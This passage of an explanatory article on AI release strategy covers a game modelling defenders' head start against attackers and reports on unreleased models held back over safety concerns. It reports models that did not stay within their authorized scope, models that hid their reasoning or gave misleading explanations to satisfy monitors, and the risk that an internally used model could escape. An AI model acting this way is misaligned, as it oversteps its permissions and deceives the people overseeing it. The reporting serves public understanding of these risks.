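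The game also leaves out rival laboratories, whose releases could end the head start early. In the calculation, the attacker stays one model behind for all 24 weeks. If an equivalent open-weight model appeared after four months, defenders would lose their advantage for about the last seven weeks. The first four months would still be useful if programmers could keep up. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used tool curl, was already spending hours a day on AI-generated reports of flaws when Anthropic announced the program. The speed of writing and testing fixes also affected the game's outcome most, so paying for more programmers might protect users as much as a longer delay would.

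### Models that may never be released

Giving defenders a head start does not solve the problem if the developer cannot control the model. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. This concern was about misalignment rather than misuse.

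*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reports similar worries at both companies, citing more than two dozen sources. According to IBTimes UK's account of that report, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the sources describe tests in which some models hid how they had reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that some employees expect technical solutions, while others want the companies to stop training new models. One option under consideration is to offer such models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

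OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, but also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Its staff would keep using the model, which could still escape or do damage from inside the company. Inc. Russia points out that the public cannot judge how serious these dangers are because the companies have not disclosed what the unreleased models can do.
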